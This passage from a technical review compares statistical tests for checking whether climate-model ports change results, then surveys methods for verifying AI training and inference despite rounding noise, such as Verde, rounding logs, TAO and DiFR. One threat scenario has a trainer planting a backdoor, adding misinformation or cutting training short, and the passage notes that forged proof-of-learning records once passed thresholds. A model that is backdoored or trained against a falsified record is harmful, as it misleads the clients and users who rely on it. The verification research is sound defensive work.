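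The radiation code makes this worse. It uses random numbers seeded with the last digits of the air pressure, so two runs whose pressures differ only in those digits draw different random numbers, and a rounding difference becomes visible in a single step. Other code amplifies differences by dividing by very small numbers (a difference of 10⁻¹⁴ divided by 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻⁶) or by switching between formulas at a threshold. When Wan and colleagues cut the time step by a factor of 1,800, to one second, the differences after the same number of steps shrank by a similar factor. Calculating radiation only once, at the start, reduced them roughly another thousandfold.

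Developers could rewrite the sensitive code, but Wan and colleagues found this slow, and they wanted a test that worked on new code as soon as it entered the model.

### Comparing time-step errors

Their alternative uses the error a model makes by advancing in finite time steps. Shorter steps bring the output closer to the exact solution of the model's equations. The difference between a run with two-second steps and one with one-second steps measures this error, and a port that solves the same equations should have an error of the same size.

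The tester runs the accepted version with both step lengths and the port with two-second steps only, then measures how far each two-second run lies from the accepted one-second run. For the port, this difference has two parts:

$$S^{\text{port}}_{2\text{s}} - S^{\text{accepted}}_{1\text{s}} = \left(S^{\text{port}}_{2\text{s}} - S^{\text{port}}_{1\text{s}}\right) + \left(S^{\text{port}}_{1\text{s}} - S^{\text{accepted}}_{1\text{s}}\right).$$

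The first bracket is the port's time-step error. The second should be negligible if the port solves the same equations. If the port solves different equations, the second bracket will normally make the total larger than the accepted version's error.

Very short steps are needed because the time-step error can hide a fault. In CAM5 the error is roughly proportional to the step length to the power 0.4, so cutting the step from 1,800 seconds to 2 reduces the error only about 15-fold. Even so, shorter steps helped reveal one of the eleven altered settings from the original trials of the ensemble consistency test. Raising the minimum humidity for high clouds from 0.8 to 0.9 had hardly any visible effect at the usual step length but an obvious one at short steps.

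The test uses 12 starting states from different months of an earlier simulation and runs each for ten simulated minutes. It calculates the root-mean-square difference for ten variables, including temperature, humidity and the number of cloud droplets, separately over land and over ocean, which gives 20 comparisons. In each, a *t*-test checks whether the port's error is larger on average than the accepted version's. The port fails if, at every minute from the fifth to the tenth, at least one of the 20 comparisons gives a probability below 0.5%.

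All eleven altered settings failed, including NU, the weakened horizontal diffusion that had passed the one-year ensemble test. Two ports that Wan and colleagues expected to pass did so, as did two small code changes, one of which moved a function to single precision. The smallest of the 20 probabilities averaged between 4.5% and 11% for the passing cases and at most 0.0016% for the failing ones.

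That is a wide gap, but Wan and colleagues left out Mira and Blue Waters, the machines that had given borderline results before. We therefore don't know how well the test would work on the cases that are hardest to judge.

Its false positive rate is also uncertain. Wan and colleagues call their threshold empirical and somewhat arbitrary. If the 20 comparisons were independent, a sound port would have about a 10% chance of at least one probability below 0.5% at any given minute. Requiring this to last from the fifth minute to the tenth lowers the rate, but probably not by much, because the simulated weather changes little from one minute to the next.

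The US Department of Energy's climate model E3SM, which grew out of the ACME project, has its own version of the test. E3SM's *Climate reproducibility (non-bit-for-bit) testing* describes a stricter rule, under which a port fails if any variable exceeds the threshold at any time step. Taken literally, this could reject more than a tenth of sound ports unless the comparisons are strongly correlated.

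The choice of variables matters more in this test than in the ensemble consistency test, which uses nearly all of the model's output. When Wan and colleagues reduced dust emissions, only one of the 20 comparisons, the number of coarse aerosol particles over land, detected the change. They note that the test would have missed it if they had left out aerosols or combined land with ocean. The test also can't check values that the model calculates only for output, such as the day's maximum temperature, because these don't affect the rest of the simulation. The runs start at midnight on 1 January and last ten minutes, so the test can't detect slow faults and would probably miss one in the drainage of deep soil water.

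Testing a port this way takes about as much computing as an ordinary 75-day simulation, and the accepted runs take about as much as one lasting seven and a half months. The test needed far less computing than the one-year ensemble test. The ultra-fast test, which appeared a year later, needs only 3,150 time steps for its ensemble and 27 for each port, compared with 10,800 and 3,600 for this test. Those step counts understate the computing the ultra-fast test needs, though, because such short runs spend most of their time starting up and writing files.

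### Comparing every grid point

Global averages work less well for the ocean. In *Evaluating statistical consistency in the ocean model component of the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hu and colleagues (2016) had only five suitable output variables: temperature, salinity, sea surface height and two components of the current. The natural spread between accepted runs also differs by orders of magnitude from place to place, and is large in the tropics and downstream of the major currents but tiny elsewhere.

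The previous check for the ocean model took five simulated days and compared only sea surface height, using a root-mean-square difference. This kind of measure had already proved inadequate when researchers replaced the model's barotropic solver, which refines an approximate answer until the remaining error falls below a chosen tolerance. They ran the model for 36 months with tolerances from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, and the root-mean-square differences in temperature barely revealed the errors caused by the loosest tolerance. Scaling the differences by the spread of an ensemble made the errors much clearer.

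The test that Baker and colleagues developed uses 40 accepted runs, which differ by a perturbation of order 10⁻¹⁴ in the starting ocean temperature. For each variable and grid point, it stores the ensemble's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the twelfth month. The user makes one new run and calculates

$$Z_i = \frac{\tilde{x}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

at every point $i$. A variable passes if at least 90% of its points lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and the run passes if all five variables do.

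Running the ocean model on 48, 192 or 384 processor cores instead of 96 put fewer than 1.2% of the temperature values out of range. Loosening the solver tolerance from the default 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁰ and doubling a vertical mixing coefficient each gave a borderline result. Multiplying that coefficient by five or ten caused a clear failure, and switching to a different method of transporting heat and salt put nearly every grid point out of range.

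The most striking result came from version 13.9 of the PGI compiler, which put between 91% and 99.8% of the points out of range, depending on the variable. Version 14.7 put at most 0.6% out of range, and the Intel and GNU compilers passed as easily. This suggests the older PGI version was at fault, although the test can't confirm it.

The 90% rule is lenient. With 40 reference runs and bell-shaped variation, about 0.5% of a sound port's points should be out of range by chance, well below the 10% allowed. But a fault that shifts every point by one and a half standard deviations would put only about 7% of them out of range, and would pass. A global mean would probably reveal that fault immediately. A severe fault would also pass if it affected less than a tenth of the ocean, since the rule counts failed points regardless of whether they are clustered.

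Baker and colleagues also excluded enclosed seas such as the Mediterranean, where the model artificially nudges the salinity towards observed values.

### How many failed grid points are too many?

If a tester compares two identical versions at 100 independent points, with a 5% false positive rate at each, five points will fail on average. *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences in weather and climate model executables* (Zeman and Schär, 2022) calculates that at least ten must fail before the result is significant at the 5% level for the whole map. With 10,000 points, 537 must fail.

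Real grid points are not independent, because weather systems extend over many grid cells. When one cell fails by chance, its neighbours often fail too. The average number of failures stays the same, but unusually high and low numbers become more common, so a rule that assumes independence will reject too many sound ports.

One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the rejected points that were false alarms. The tester sorts the probabilities from all $N$ points, $p_{(1)} \leq p_{(2)} \leq \dots \leq p_{(N)}$, and finds the largest one that satisfies

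$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{N}\,\alpha.$$

That point and all those with smaller probabilities count as failures. With 10,000 points and α = 5%, a point can fail on its own only if its probability is 0.000005 or less, but 100 points can fail together if each has a probability of 0.0005 or less. According to Zeman and Schär, the method has also worked in practice for spatially correlated data. Mahajan used it in 2021 to compare annual averages from E3SM's ocean model at each grid point, and detected very small changes to a tuning parameter.

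Zeman and Schär measure the effect of the correlation directly. They use COSMO, a regional weather and climate model, on a grid of about 10,000 cells that covers most of Europe. They make a reference ensemble and a control ensemble from the accepted version, and a third ensemble from the new version. At each cell they apply the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the values from two ensembles together and checks whether one ensemble's values tend to rank higher.

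First they draw many random subsets from the control and reference ensembles and record the share of cells where the two differ significantly. This gives the share of local rejections to expect when nothing has changed. They then repeat the comparison with the new version in place of the control. The new version fails if its average share of rejections is at or above the 95th percentile of the control's.

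The control also handles variables such as rainfall. Many cells have no rain in any run, so their local tests almost never reject, even if the two versions are very different. A fixed limit of 5% could then pass a faulty version, whereas the control shows that the normal rejection rate for rainfall is lower. The disadvantage is that the procedure's false positive rate is hard to calculate. Zeman and Schär say only that it is well below 5%, because the procedure compares an average of many subsets with a limit that applies to individual ones.

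Zeman and Schär's ensembles start from relatively large perturbations, which change wind, pressure, temperature, humidity and cloud water by up to one part in 10,000, or 0.028 K for a temperature of 280 K. Single precision can easily represent such changes, so the perturbations don't vanish as they did in the attempt to test MPAS-A. They also found that after a few hours the spread was very similar to that from perturbations of 10⁻¹⁶. However, the tester can't take advantage of the first few time steps, when runs with tiny perturbations are still close together and small faults are easiest to see.

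Zeman and Schär tried the method on changes including a tiny amount of extra diffusion, a switch to single precision and a major system update of their supercomputer. They report that it was highly sensitive even to very small changes, but that many were detectable only in the first hours. Averaging over space made the test less sensitive to small-scale effects such as diffusion. Such averaging need not hide these effects completely, since the ultra-fast ensemble test averages over the whole globe and still detected the weaker diffusion in CESM every time.

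The choice of statistical test at each cell made little difference. The overall test did not require a fine grid either. At a spacing of 50 kilometres, 50 runs of ten simulated days took three to four hours on one node of the supercomputer.

### Two ensembles of similar size

Before E3SM had statistical tests, its developers could not reliably separate harmless numerical changes from changes to the climate. E3SM's *OP-E8.4 Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit* explains that they therefore had to treat every change that altered the bits as a change to the climate. Each such change went through a long review that often depended on subjective expert opinion.

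Mahajan and others developed tests for this purpose that use about as many new runs as accepted ones. For a single variable, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which plots the share of each ensemble's runs that fall below each value and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If the versions are the same, it shouldn't matter which runs are labelled "new", so the tester can pool all the runs, shuffle the labels many times and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This removes the need for a separate control ensemble.

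More new runs make small shifts easier to detect. If a fault shifts a variable by one standard deviation, the average of three new runs would be about 1.7 standard errors from a precisely known reference, which could easily be chance. With 30 runs in each ensemble, the averages would typically be 3.9 standard errors apart. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also detect a change in the spread or shape of a distribution, which is hard to detect with three runs. But the tester has to do the extra runs for every port.

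*Exploring an Ensemble-Based Approach to Atmospheric Climate Modeling and Testing at Scale* (Mahajan, Gaddis and colleagues, 2017) compared one-year runs of a model compiled with different settings. Some optimisations changed the output without affecting the climate's averages, variability or extremes, while aggressive ones produced a significantly different climate. The test for extremes used each year's highest daily temperature and rainfall. Zeman and Schär note that it was considerably less sensitive than the test on averages. This is probably because each run supplies only one maximum per grid point, and maxima vary a lot from year to year.

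Mahajan and colleagues also found that an ensemble of short runs had a different distribution of global annual averages from one long run. The long run contained slow natural variations that the short ones didn't have time to develop. Someone who compared short new runs with a long accepted run could therefore reject a sound port because the runs had different lengths.

In 2019, Mahajan and colleagues tried two tests that compare all the variables together, the energy test and the kernel test. Zeman and Schär report that both generally needed more runs than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to reach the same confidence, even though a fault can alter the relationship between variables without changing any one of them much. The energy test compares the distances between runs of different versions with the distances between runs of the same version. It may need more runs because noise from the many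 unaffected variables enters those distances and obscures changes in the few affected ones.

#### EC-Earth: five runs of 20 years

In 2020, Massonnet and colleagues proposed a test for EC-Earth, a European climate model, that uses far fewer but much longer runs. Each ensemble has five members, each covering 20 simulated years, according to Price-Broncucia and colleagues. The test compares monthly averages at each grid cell with a standard set of reference values and combines the results into one score per variable. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the scores from two computers.

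This revealed significant differences in 4 of 13 variables for EC-Earth 3.1 and none for version 3.2. Zeman and Schär report that Massonnet and colleagues suspected a bug in version 3.1 that developers had fixed by the next version. That would fit both results, but five runs are too few for the version 3.2 result to be strong evidence that the machines agree.

With five runs on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level only if every score from one machine is higher than every score from the other. A sound port has a 0.8% chance of this for a given variable. The test detects a fault that shifts the scores by two standard deviations only about 38% of the time, and one that shifts them by three standard deviations about 77% of the time.

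The long runs partly make up for this, because averaging over 20 years removes much of the year-to-year variation. If the years were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single year, so a shift of two standard deviations would be small in absolute terms. Long runs also give slow faults time to appear. But each machine has to simulate 100 years in all, which is practical for an occasional move to a new computer but hardly for every change to the code.

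#### Do different machines behave like different starting states?

Zeman and Schär describe a study relevant to all of these tests, in which Knight and colleagues (2007) analysed more than 57,000 climate simulations from climateprediction.net. The simulations had different model settings and starting states, and ran on many kinds of hardware and software. Knight and colleagues found that changing the hardware or software had a small effect compared with changing the settings, and that one could treat it like a change to the starting state. This supports the basic assumption of ensemble testing. It doesn't rule out exceptions such as fused multiply-add, because an effect that is small compared with that of changing the settings can still make a model fail a sensitive test.

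### Letting a classifier find the difference

In *HECT*, Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020) propose replacing principal components with a machine-learning classifier, because they are concerned that global averages and a limited number of components discard too much information. Nine time steps of the atmosphere model contain about 1.7 billion numbers, which the ultra-fast test reduces to 50 scores.

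The classifier estimates the probability $\hat{r}(X)$ that a run $X$ came from the new version. If the versions are indistinguishable, the best estimate for every run is simply the share of new runs in the data, $\hat{\pi}$. The test statistic measures how far the estimates depart from this share:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m}\left(\hat{r}(X_i) - \hat{\pi}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of accepted runs and $n$ the number of new ones.

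For example, with 350 accepted runs and three new ones, $\hat{\pi}$ is 0.85%. A classifier that finds no difference gives every run a probability of 0.85%, so $\hat{T}$ is zero. If the classifier separates the versions perfectly, $\hat{T}$ is about 0.0084. But a flexible classifier could memorise the three new runs and produce a high $\hat{T}$ even if nothing had changed. The tester therefore also calculates $\hat{T}$ for sets of accepted runs, to learn what values to expect when there is no real difference.

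The choice of classifier depends on the data. Dalmasso and colleagues suggest image-recognition networks for global maps, which could detect local changes that averaging hides, and recurrent networks for sequences of time steps. The classifier could also show where and when the versions differ, which would help developers find the cause.

However, the paper proposes experiments but reports no results. The main difficulty is likely to be the small number of runs. A classifier would have to learn from 350 examples, each with up to 1.7 billion values, and only a handful would come from the new version. Dalmasso and colleagues plan to explore transfer learning, in which a network starts from what it learned on other data. They also say that some averaging or selection of variables may still be necessary.

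### Forcing the outputs to match

Developers can sometimes restore bit-for-bit agreement by restricting what the compiler may do. Version 15 of Intel's compiler had failed the ensemble consistency test at an aggressive optimisation level but not at the ordinary one. Wan and colleagues report that the wrong answers appear only without a setting called `-fp-model`, which limits optimisations that can change floating-point results. With suitable values of this setting, the two optimisation levels gave bit-for-bit identical output, so developers could avoid the problem without giving up the compiler.

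Getting identical results on two kinds of processor takes more work. Zeman and Schär describe how Schär and colleagues did this in 2020 for the ordinary-processor and GPU versions of COSMO. They limited how far the compiler could rearrange instructions, and used a program to add parentheses to every mathematical expression in the model, which fixed the order of operations. The reproducible version was 37% slower on ordinary processors and 13% slower on GPUs. These slowdowns are small compared with the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B's reproducible training, but COSMO's developers still don't normally enforce reproducibility, because of the lost speed and the effort.

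When this works, it settles the question for that port, with no false positive rate to estimate. But it guarantees only that the two versions agree, so any bug in the original will be in both. It also can't be used for changes that have to alter the arithmetic, such as a faster algorithm or a move to single precision.

### Ports to GPUs

GPUs have made exact agreement harder to achieve. Price-Broncucia and colleagues (2025) wrote that it might become impossible as more models combine GPUs with ordinary processors. Altuntas and colleagues (2025) reported that modellers increasingly use ensemble tests, but that experts may still have to judge the output when the bits don't match.

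COSMO's developers ported the model to GPUs by rewriting its core equations with GridTools, a specialised language that can target different processors, and adding compiler instructions to the parameterizations to mark what should run on the GPU. To see whether the GPU version behaved differently, Zeman and Schär compiled the same source code for ordinary processors, kept the settings identical and compared the two ensembles. The accompanying dataset, *Data for "An Ensemble-Based Statistical Methodology"* (2021), contains 600 five-day runs of the GPU version, 200 of the version for ordinary processors and 200 of a single-precision GPU version.

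MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, adopted the single-precision version for its forecasts after evaluating it carefully. The soil model and parts of the radiation code still use double precision, because the developers noticed discrepancies when they tried to convert them. On one node, single precision made the simulations only about 1.1 times faster. But it also needs much less memory, so a simulation that would otherwise need four nodes can often run on two, which reduces the total compute used by a factor of about 1.4.

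Altuntas and colleagues recommend adding formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has a stated property. They used CIVL, a tool that can analyse parallel programs, to verify a bug fix in an ocean mixing scheme. Such tools can also check whether a sequential and a parallel program would give the same result if arithmetic were exact. In principle, this could distinguish a harmless reordering of operations from an off-by-one error without running simulations. So far climate modellers have made little use of formal verification, partly because the existing tools don't suit their programs. A proof about one routine also doesn't cover the rest of a model with millions of lines of code.

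The table compares the statistical tests. All of them except HECT have published trials, but those trials used different models and faults, so you can't use the results to rank the tests by sensitivity.

| Test | What it compares | Runs | Changes detected | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-step convergence | Errors in 10 variables, over land and ocean separately | 24 accepted and 12 new, 10 minutes each | All 11 altered CAM5 settings | Misses slow faults and values calculated only for output |
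| Ocean consistency test | 5 variables at every grid point | 40 accepted and 1 new, 12 months each | Stronger mixing, different transport method, faulty results with PGI 13.9 | Passes faults that affect under 10% of points |
| Local tests for COSMO | Selected maps, cell by cell | Three ensembles, days to months | Very small changes, often only in the first hours | False positive rate is hard to calculate |
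| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on annual averages | Distribution of each variable's global mean | Two ensembles of similar size, 1 year each | Aggressive compiler optimisation | Every port needs many new runs |
| EC-Earth test | One score per variable, based on monthly maps | 5 per machine, 20 years each | Differences between machines in 4 of 13 variables in version 3.1 | Low sensitivity with five runs, and 100 simulated years per machine |
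| HECT | Maps or time series, through a classifier | Hundreds accepted and a few new | No published trials | Very few new runs to learn from |
| Perturbation growth | Temperature difference at each time step | 2 accepted and 1 new, 2 days each | Gross errors in older models | Does not work with CAM5 |

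## How do verifiers of AI training handle numerical noise today?

A verifier of AI training checks a claim that particular data, code and a starting checkpoint produced particular weights. The claim must also specify the random seed and the order of the data.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune a large language model on the start-up's data. The company could add misinformation, plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger), or stop training early to save money. Donaghy and colleagues want users of an open model to be able to confirm that it came from the published data, because a few data points can be enough to create a backdoor. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, focus on scientific papers, whose readers must trust the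 reported results or repeat expensive training runs.

In principle, the trainer could prove cryptographically that every calculation was correct. But Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier on 16 images. With their own method, training and re-executing a similar step took six seconds.

Rounding is also a problem for verifiers who re-execute training. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with identical software, seeds and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types ended with different weights. A verifier can either get the trainer to use calculations that other machines can reproduce exactly, or decide how large a difference to accept.

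### Making machines agree exactly

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, introduced RepOps, a library of neural-network operations that add numbers in the same order on every GPU. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a separate sum:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik}B_{kj}.$$

A GPU can calculate different entries in any order, or all at once, without affecting the result. Only the order of the $K$ terms within each sum matters, so RepOps adds those one after another. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices still gives the GPU about a million independent sums to run in parallel. Smaller matrices leave more of the GPU idle, which makes the slowdown worse.

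Arun and colleagues measured how much slower RepOps was than PyTorch, the usual software, on an older GPU (T4) and a more powerful one (A100).

| Task | Extra time on a T4 | Extra time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 74% | 84% |
| Training DistilBERT | 258% | 312% |
| Running Llama-1B (about a billion weights) | 218% | 58% |
| Training Llama-1B | 374% | 67% |

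Once honest training runs produce weights that are identical to the last bit, the parties can compare hashes instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Comparing hashes makes it easy to locate a disagreement, but it only works without rounding noise, because hashes don't show whether two files are nearly the same.

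In Verde, a client gives the same job to at least two trainers. Suppose they train for 8,000 steps and report different final weights. Each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, and a referee compares the checkpoints' hashes to find the first interval in which the trainers diverged. The trainers repeat those 400 steps with a hash every 20, then repeat the first disputed group of 20 with a hash at every step. Repeating about 5% of the run narrows the dispute to one step. The referee then compares the trainers' hashes for each operator (a basic calculation, such as a matrix multiplication) within that step and recalculates the first one they disagree on. Arun and colleagues estimate that this recalculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

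The referee can reach the right answer only if at least one trainer is honest. Hiring a second trainer also doubles the cost, not counting any slowdown from RepOps. The 2025 version supported only 32-bit arithmetic, because GPUs follow the IEEE standard less consistently at 16 bits. It also limited each trainer to one GPU.

Donaghy and colleagues have since removed the one-GPU limit. For OPEN-1B, they fixed the order in which 48 GPUs combine their gradients and made the data order independent of the number of machines. An auditor with one GPU can replay a step by doing each of the 48 GPUs' work in turn and adding the results in the same order as the cluster.

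The fivefold slowdown they report for OPEN-1B understates how much reproducibility slows training, because it compares 8-bit reproducible training with ordinary 16-bit training. When both used 16 bits, the reproducible version was about 8.8 times slower on 48 GPUs and 12.2 times slower on eight. Hashing the model's state added six seconds to every step. Partly because of these delays, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on standard benchmarks.

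Auditing is also slow. Based on measurements by Donaghy and colleagues, one of the cluster's GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay a step. If all steps were the same size, there were roughly 85,000 of them, so a single GPU would need more than two years to check them all. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check some of the steps.

### Logging the rounding decisions

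Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer calculates each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds it to 32 bits before continuing. The 64-bit results from two GPUs may differ in the last digits, but rounding usually removes the difference.

Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both machines round to three significant digits. If the trainer gets 2.34499 and the auditor gets 2.34501, the trainer rounds to 2.34 and the auditor to 2.35. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer records a direction only when its result is near a boundary, and otherwise writes "ignore", because copying the direction elsewhere can cause a mismatch. For example, if the trainer gets 2.34001 and the auditor gets 2.33999, both results round to 2.34, but the auditor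 would get 2.33 if it copied the trainer and rounded down.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on every pairing of their three GPU types. They fully trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Rounding without the log did not stop the runs from diverging. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

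The log is the main obstacle to larger runs. Even after compression, GPT-2's log took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, although the auditor used only about 20 of the entries. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a step as large as OPEN-1B's would need more than 180 gigabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Rounding to fewer bits removed every mismatch in these trials with little effect on the finished models, but it made training slower. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several GPUs to future work.

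Arun and colleagues object that differences between GPUs aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. If they don't, an honest trainer and auditor could round to different values even with the log.

When exact replay works, it is a much stronger check than an ensemble test. An honest trainer always passes, and the auditor detects any change that affects the weights in the steps they replay, even a single altered data point. But the trainer has to use reproducible operations or keep rounding logs from the start. A verifier can't apply either method afterwards to a model trained with ordinary software on different hardware.

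### Setting limits for each operation

The other approach is to accept small differences. An early example is proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier reruns some of the training between them and checks whether the resulting weights are within a set distance of the trainer's. These thresholds proved unreliable because errors from hardware differences allowed people to forge records that passed.

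*OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking training through gradients, notes that many replay methods still reduce a whole segment to one number, the distance between the final weights. Root-mean-square distances had the same weakness in MPAS-A, where the off-by-one error barely affected them.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, set limits for each operator instead. They use two kinds of limit. One comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a program adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ one after another and gets $\hat{s}$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then

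$$|\hat{s} - s| \leq \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error from a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. The formula applies to any hardware that follows the IEEE standard, but it assumes that every rounding error could be as large as possible and in the same direction.

For example, suppose a sum has 4,096 terms, each about 1 in size, with random signs. The total will typically be around 64, and the formula allows an error of about 1. Yao and colleagues prefer a tighter version, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. Its limit grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it allows an error of only about 0.06. Under those assumptions, the error stays within the limit with a probability of at least 99.93%. However, the assumptions might not hold for every operation. For example, fused multiply-add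 (FMA) may bias the errors.

The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of GPU. For each operator and pair of GPUs, they compared the outputs number by number and recorded the absolute and relative differences at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The limit at each percentile is three times the largest value they saw for any input and pair of GPUs, which leaves a safety margin.

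Using percentiles, the verifier can detect a change that makes many small errors larger without producing any unusually large ones. In the language models tested, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

If a challenger's output differs from the original by more than the measured thresholds allow, the two parties narrow the dispute to one operator, much as in Verde. They choose which part of the calculation to examine next by using the thresholds instead of comparing hashes, which would differ even if both parties were honest. The models had 1,000 to 5,000 operators, and splitting the disputed part in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's total computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once. If the final operator's output is outside the theoretical limit, the party that produced it loses. Otherwise, a committee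 recalculates that operator and votes using the measured thresholds, which gives the right answer if most members are honest.

None of 1,000 honest inputs triggered a dispute, even without the safety margin, and simulated attacks on the measured thresholds failed. Zero false alarms in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the rate may be higher on hardware outside the calibration. Yao and colleagues warn that a new device or software library could cause disputes between honest parties, and recommend updating the thresholds when this happens.

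#### From one output to a training run

These experiments covered only inference, which means running a finished model. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the method to training by finding the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operator within it.

Thresholds for individual operators assume that both parties start from the same inputs. After one honest training step on two types of GPU, the weights differ slightly, so the next step starts from different numbers. A verifier could avoid this by starting every replayed step from the trainer's weights, but the trainer would then have to save the weights after each step or recreate them exactly. If the verifier replays a longer segment instead, someone has to set a limit on how far the weights of two honest runs may drift apart, and the operator thresholds don't provide one.

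The verifier would also need thresholds for calculations that occur only in training, such as gradients and optimiser updates. Yao and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on 32-bit inference, but much of today's training uses fewer bits, which produces larger rounding errors.

### Learning what honest runs look like

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) bases its threshold on a collection of honest runs, as climate modellers do. It checks inference, not training, but its results show how the choice of honest runs affects what a test can detect.

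A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to choose one is to add random noise to the scores and take the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so rounding is the only honest reason for them to choose different tokens. When the choices differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's own favourite:

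$$\delta = z_{\text{verifier's token}} - z_{\text{provider's token}},$$

where $z$ is a token's score after adding the noise. If the verifier gives "cat" 7.31 and "dog" 7.30, then a provider who chose "dog" may have been affected by rounding. If "dog" scores only 4.00, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

More than 98% of tokens usually match, so one token provides little evidence, and the verifier averages $\delta$ over many. Karvonen and colleagues collected about a million tokens from each of several honest setups, which used different GPUs, different numbers of GPUs and two software packages. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the test could almost perfectly identify a provider who had compressed the weights to four bits from only 300 tokens of output.

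With the two smaller models tested, combining honest setups hardly affected the results. With a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it hid the smallest changes. One was an increase in temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, from 1.0 to 1.1. The test on average scores could no longer distinguish this from the variation between honest setups. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software. Pooling machines in a climate ensemble also risks hiding small changes.

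Karvonen and colleagues had already left one honest setup out of the combined data for that model. It used different software, and its rounding differences were about as large as those caused by storing the model's working memory at lower precision, a change they wanted the test to detect. They say the user ultimately decides whether to accept such differences. CESM's developers also had to decide whether to accept the differences caused by FMA.

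Inference is easier to verify than training in one respect, because the verifier feeds the provider's text back into the model. A rounding difference at one token therefore can't change the text that the verifier uses for later tokens. In training, each step changes the weights that the next step uses, so a rounding difference can carry forward.

#### Work on training in 2026

Liu and Sharma verify training by combining quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional requests to replay part of the run. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, spread over several GPUs, and report that it adds little work for the trainer. They also say that a verifier can make the probability of rejecting a bad run as high as desired. A verifier can do this by repeating challenges. For example, if each challenge had an independent 20% chance of exposing a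 false record, ten would have an 89% chance. But repeating challenges also raises the chance of a false alarm against an honest trainer.

*SciCheck* tests whether a run looks like a genuine run of the declared procedure, which is close to what the ensemble consistency test checks. Before training, the trainer publishes a "blueprint" that specifies the data, the network's architecture and the training procedure. The method then assesses the run with a neural network called an Anomaly Transformer and replays short segments of the run.

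#### Repeated runs in MLPerf

MLPerf, an industry benchmark for machine learning, already uses repeated reference runs. It measures how quickly computer systems can train a model to a set level of quality. The number of passes through the data that this takes varies with the random seed, so the benchmark uses several runs of a reference implementation to establish how many passes are normal. The results are called reference convergence points.

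A submission may need more passes than the reference, but it fails if it needs significantly fewer, since it may have gained an unfair advantage by changing the training procedure. The test statistically compares the submission with an ensemble of accepted runs, but it uses only one number per run, so two models trained on different data could both pass.

#### Has anyone tried the climate method?

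None of the methods described here tests training the way climate modellers test a port. TAO measures thousands of operators, but compares each with its own limits and doesn't check for unusual combinations of small differences, which might reveal a change. DiFR allows for variation between honest setups, but mainly uses an average score. MLPerf repeats whole training runs, but with different seeds, so the results vary far more than they would from rounding alone.

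No published test seems to repeat a segment of training with tiny perturbations and check new runs against the joint distribution of many measurements. The research is recent and spread across several fields, though, so someone may already have tried it.

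## What would an ensemble test of a training run look like?

A verifier could build an ensemble test for AI training from existing parts. Such a test is not yet an established method, so its error rates and costs have been calculated rather than measured in experiments.

### Replaying one segment many times

Suppose a trainer saved checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 40,100 and claims that 100 ordinary training steps on particular data lead from the first to the second. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, and repeats the 100 steps on the claimed data in the claimed order. Different hardware is unlikely to reproduce the second checkpoint exactly, so the verifier replays the segment several hundred times, varying only things that could also have differed on an honest trainer's machines.

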